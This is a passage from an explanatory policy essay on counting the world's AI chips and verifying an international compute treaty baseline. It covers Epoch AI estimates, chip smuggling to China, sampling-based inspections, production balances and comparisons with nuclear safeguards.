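No government or international body publishes a count of AI chips. The fullest public estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. This hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much power as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

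A later estimate, for the end of 2025, is about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten quote it as 20.2 million chips, but it matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. By owner it breaks down roughly as follows:

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together | 9.3 | 46% |
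| CoreWeave (a cloud company) and xAI (an AI developer) | 1.4 | 7% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 | 5–6% |
| Other and unknown owners | 3.4 | 17% |

According to Epoch AI, the five largest American owners of AI chips increased their combined share of the world's AI computing capacity from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. This concentration makes a baseline easier to establish, because inspectors could cover most of the world's declared capacity by dealing with five companies.

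Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the shipments by maker for the last quarter of 2025:

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The total is about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in one quarter, or some 49,000 a day. An agreement would therefore have to fix the date of its baseline. If two states described their stocks as of dates a week apart, the world total could be wrong by over 300,000 H100-equivalents even if neither hid any chips. The IAEA's rule that an initial report describes the stock on one particular day would be even more important for chips than for nuclear material.

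The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate after the end of 2025, the world had about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

### How analysts make these estimates, and how wrong they can be

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's reported revenue by estimated prices. The result depends heavily on the price used, since a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each but only 25,000 at $40,000. Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment totals, which makes this the most reliable of the estimates.

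Chips that companies design for themselves bring in no such sales revenue. In its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI bases its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips on two large data centres, which held about 1.3 million of them in January 2026. It assumes that these are perhaps half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.6 million. The total would be 3.25 million if the share were 40 per cent, and about 2.2 million if it were 60 per cent.

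Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. The project does not subtract retired chips or cover smaller makers.

Estimating how many chips each owner has adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on Nvidia's statements about how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and on analysts' estimates of each customer's share. Such estimates can differ widely. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024. Meta had said that January that it planned to buy 340,000, but never confirmed whether it bought that many.

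Data-centre power gives a partly independent check on chip counts. CoreWeave reported 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the company's disclosures and Nvidia's sales mix to estimate that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying the 850 megawatts by the number of chips per megawatt at another large site gives 734,000, which is 6 per cent lower.

A site's power draw is less useful for estimating its computing capacity if inspectors don't know which chips it has. According to Epoch AI, an H100 with its supporting equipment takes about 1,470 watts. A newer B200 takes about 2,080 watts but does the work of roughly two and a half H100s. So 100 megawatts could run about 68,000 H100s, or enough B200s to match about 120,000 H100s.

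Arithmetic errors can also distort counts of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that its public dataset overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, because the project had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the category of other owners. The accidental error, corrected in April 2026, was about as large as the total attributed to Chinese companies.

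None of this establishes where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover physical location, and American companies often build data centres abroad. The project attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, even if somebody in another country uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the world's stock, though it was looking only for the largest sites. In October 2026 Epoch AI also began to estimate national shares from customs records. These can show which country a chip entered, but not which building it went to or whether it later left the country.

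### Smuggled and untraced chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives buyers there a reason to acquire them secretly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end has fairly direct support. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

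Earlier estimates were even less certain. In a 2025 study published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, a figure Grunewald and Fist call patchy and probably unreliable. Their overall estimate for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Scher and colleagues put the total smuggled by 2025 at 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

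Trade statistics provide another kind of evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The checks on British plutonium shipments likewise compared each government's figure for the same transfer. But customs offices also differ in how they classify, value and date goods, so smuggling may not account for the whole gap.

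C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

A chip can also be untraced without being smuggled. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the large named companies, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the cluster could be larger because a known company could also keep some of its chips in a secret building.

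Smuggled chips would be a problem for a baseline even in an honest state, because their owners would have to admit to a government, and indirectly to foreign inspectors, that they had obtained the chips illegally. Managers of Soviet plants with unrecorded uranium had a similar reason to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy such chips or pay the owners to move them into monitored facilities. This would probably work better on small firms than on a state programme.

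### Checking declared chips by random sample

Once a state has submitted its register, inspectors can check it by item accounting, and they don't need to count every chip. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips on the register are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is then 0.99, and the chance that n chosen chips are all present is:

0.99ⁿ

This falls just below 5 per cent at n = 299. If inspectors pick 299 chips at random and find every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are missing. The number hardly depends on the size of the register, so it is the same for one million chips as for ten million. Smaller shortfalls take more work:

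| Share of declared chips missing | Missing chips, if the state declared 10 million | Random checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose individual chips at random, rather than choosing convenient buildings. Suppose a state declares 10 million chips spread evenly over 1,000 sites, but ten of those sites are empty. A random selection of 299 chips would send inspectors to about 260 different sites. If they instead visited 30 sites at random and counted every chip there, they would count some 300,000 chips but miss all ten empty sites about three times in four.

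Inspectors would also have to check that each chip matches its label. A state could put a false serial number on a cheaper chip, or show the same chip at two sites on different days. Running a test program on each chip would expose most cheap substitutes, and visiting the sites at nearly the same time would make it harder to move chips between them. The IAEA's team timed its visits this way in South Africa in August 1992.

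These checks test only whether the register's entries are correct. If a state has 10 million chips and accurately declares 9 million of them, inspectors will find all 299 chips in their sample, and would find all 9 million if they checked every one. More checks do not improve the chance of finding the undeclared million, because inspectors sample only from the register.

Unlike plutonium, chips have serial numbers, which offer a way around this problem. Inspectors could draw the sample from the manufacturer's list of chips delivered to the country and ask the state to show where those chips are now. If 1 per cent of the delivered chips were missing from the register, 299 checks would probably reveal it. The same test would then check completeness for chips on the manufacturer's list, but not for chips that arrived by another route or came from a manufacturer that is helping the state to hide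 them.

The method also needs a good explanation for every chip that the state cannot show inspectors. The state may have sold some abroad or thrown some away before the treaty required records, and an inspector who selects one of these chips for checking can't immediately tell whether the state is hiding it.

### A balance of chip production

The other test is a sum like the one for uranium at Valindaba. For a country that makes its own chips and imports none, it is:

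made − exported − scrapped = declared

If a hypothetical country has made 10 million chips, exported 3 million and scrapped 500,000, it should declare 6.5 million. A 1 per cent error in the production figure would be 100,000 chips. That many H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and the 10²⁷ limit in about four months. They would also make 6,250 groups of 16, the size at which Scher and colleagues' draft requires a declaration.

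Errors in the export and scrap figures add to this uncertainty. If each figure was also uncertain by 100,000 and the three errors were independent, the combined uncertainty would be about 173,000.

In principle, such a balance can be far more accurate than the one at Valindaba, because a factory's chips can be counted exactly. Errors would come from missing or false records and from disagreements about what to count.

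The number of rejected chips is the most obvious figure to falsify. Some chips on every wafer (the silicon disc on which factories make them) fail their tests. If a factory makes 10 million chips and records 15 per cent as failures when only 14 per cent failed, it has 100,000 working chips that appear in no account. Soviet enterprises reportedly built up reserves from their permitted losses in a similar way. Inspectors could prevent this for new chips by attending the tests, but for chips made in 2023 they would have to rely on the company's records.

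A second balance, based on memory, could help check the number of advanced AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make it. If a type of AI chip uses eight stacks and the memory makers have delivered 80 million stacks for it, there should be about 10 million of those AI chips, apart from spares and failures. A forger would have to falsify the processor and memory records consistently, at companies that may be in different countries.

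Inspectors should also balance each chip model separately, because models differ in computing power and in what they do well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. These equal only about 224,000 H100s in computing power. If inspectors counted only the number of chips, a state could replace 100,000 missing H100s with 100,000 H20s and its books would still balance, though its computing power would have fallen by about 85,000 H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents are an incomplete measure too, since an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model, according to ChinaTalk.

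### Where chips resemble nuclear material

The strongest similarity between AI chips and nuclear material is that few organisations can make either. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories cannot currently make the best AI chips, because they would be too large and complex to hide.

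Taiwan's status would complicate access to TSMC, but nuclear safeguards offer a precedent. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT. Chips made in China pose a separate difficulty, because if China's declaration were in doubt, the factory records used to check it would come from China itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China.

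Records of chip sales should also be in better condition than those of most nuclear programmes, because nearly all the important chips are only a few years old. Several companies and countries hold invoices, delivery papers and tax files, and the people who wrote them are still working. Power use also leaves evidence outside the owner's control, much as steam from cooling towers did at Yongbyon and Dimona.

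### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips are resold and rented in ways that plutonium is not. Nvidia often delivers them to companies that assemble servers, which sell the servers to distributors or cloud companies, which may rent them to customers abroad. According to Epoch AI, a chip counts as sold when it reaches the first of these buyers, weeks or months before it runs in a data centre. At the end of 2025 Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory that the ownership figures leave out. A baseline would have to assign every chip in a warehouse or in transit to somebody.

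AI chips are also harder to define than plutonium, because no sharp line separates them from other processors. Graphics cards for video games can run and train small models, and households own very large numbers of them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues include any hardware that owners could effectively convert to AI work, and rely on the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to spare individuals. A state could try to avoid the count by buying consumer cards in bulk, although it would need more space, power and effort to get the same result.

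Plutonium-239 made in 1960 is still nearly as usable as it was then, while AI hardware generally lasts several years. A hidden store of chips would lose much of its value within a decade, so a past failure to declare it would gradually stop mattering. But frequent replacement makes it easier for a state to claim that missing chips were scrapped. Scher and colleagues' rule that inspectors must certify every destruction would prevent false claims only about scrapping after the treaty takes effect.

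The most important difference is that a chip carries no physical record of where it has been. Nobody has shown that a chip that ran for a year in a hidden building differs measurably from one that ran in a declared building. Software logs might show a difference, but the owner can erase them. If a state destroyed its sales records and moved its chips, inspectors would have no equivalent of the 90 graphite samples from Trawsfynydd to reconstruct what it once had. They would depend on documents, people and finding the chips themselves.

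### Objections to a baseline

Governments would probably object first that a register of chips is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in known facilities partly because these are easier to disable, and their draft permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against a state that pursues superintelligence. A state that expected a dispute would have good reason to leave some chips off the register. North Korea raised a similar objection in 1993 to opening military sites.

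A baseline would also record an unequal distribution of chips. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's stock by Epoch AI's estimate, or perhaps 9 per cent with the median figure for smuggled chips, while five American companies own more than 70 per cent. A rule that froze those shares would face the objection that Pakistan raises about fissile material. Scher and colleagues avoid a simple freeze by restricting what everyone may do with the chips, and they acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead as a result. China would therefore find their proposal easier to accept than a freeze, while the United States would find it harder.

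Companies worry that inspectors with regular access might learn more than the treaty needs, because the locations and connections of chips reveal how the companies build and what they plan. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They would verify only uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. This protects small users but leaves out the small clusters that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous.

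Koopmanschap and Barten point to a more basic weakness, which is that inspectors who cannot find hidden sites monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". As algorithms improve, a forbidden model will need fewer chips, so the limit has to fall, and the sites that matter become smaller and harder to find. A register that is adequate one year might therefore be inadequate three years later, even if no chips have moved.

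Inspectors could instead skip the baseline and track only new chips, as supporters of a narrow fissile material treaty would do with plutonium. The argument is much stronger for chips because their stock has been growing fast. If it kept growing 2.5 times a year, the chips that existed when tracking began would make up 40 per cent of the total after one year and 16 per cent after two. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that if inspectors controlled all new production, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start.

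The untraced chips' share of the total shrinks only because the total grows, and they would not lose any computing power over two years. A million untraced H100-equivalents from 2025 could still carry out a training run of 10²⁷ calculations in about twelve days, if their owner could connect them. Tracking new chips would stop that owner from adding more, so the remaining risk would depend on how long the old ones kept working and how quickly the amount of calculation needed for training fell.
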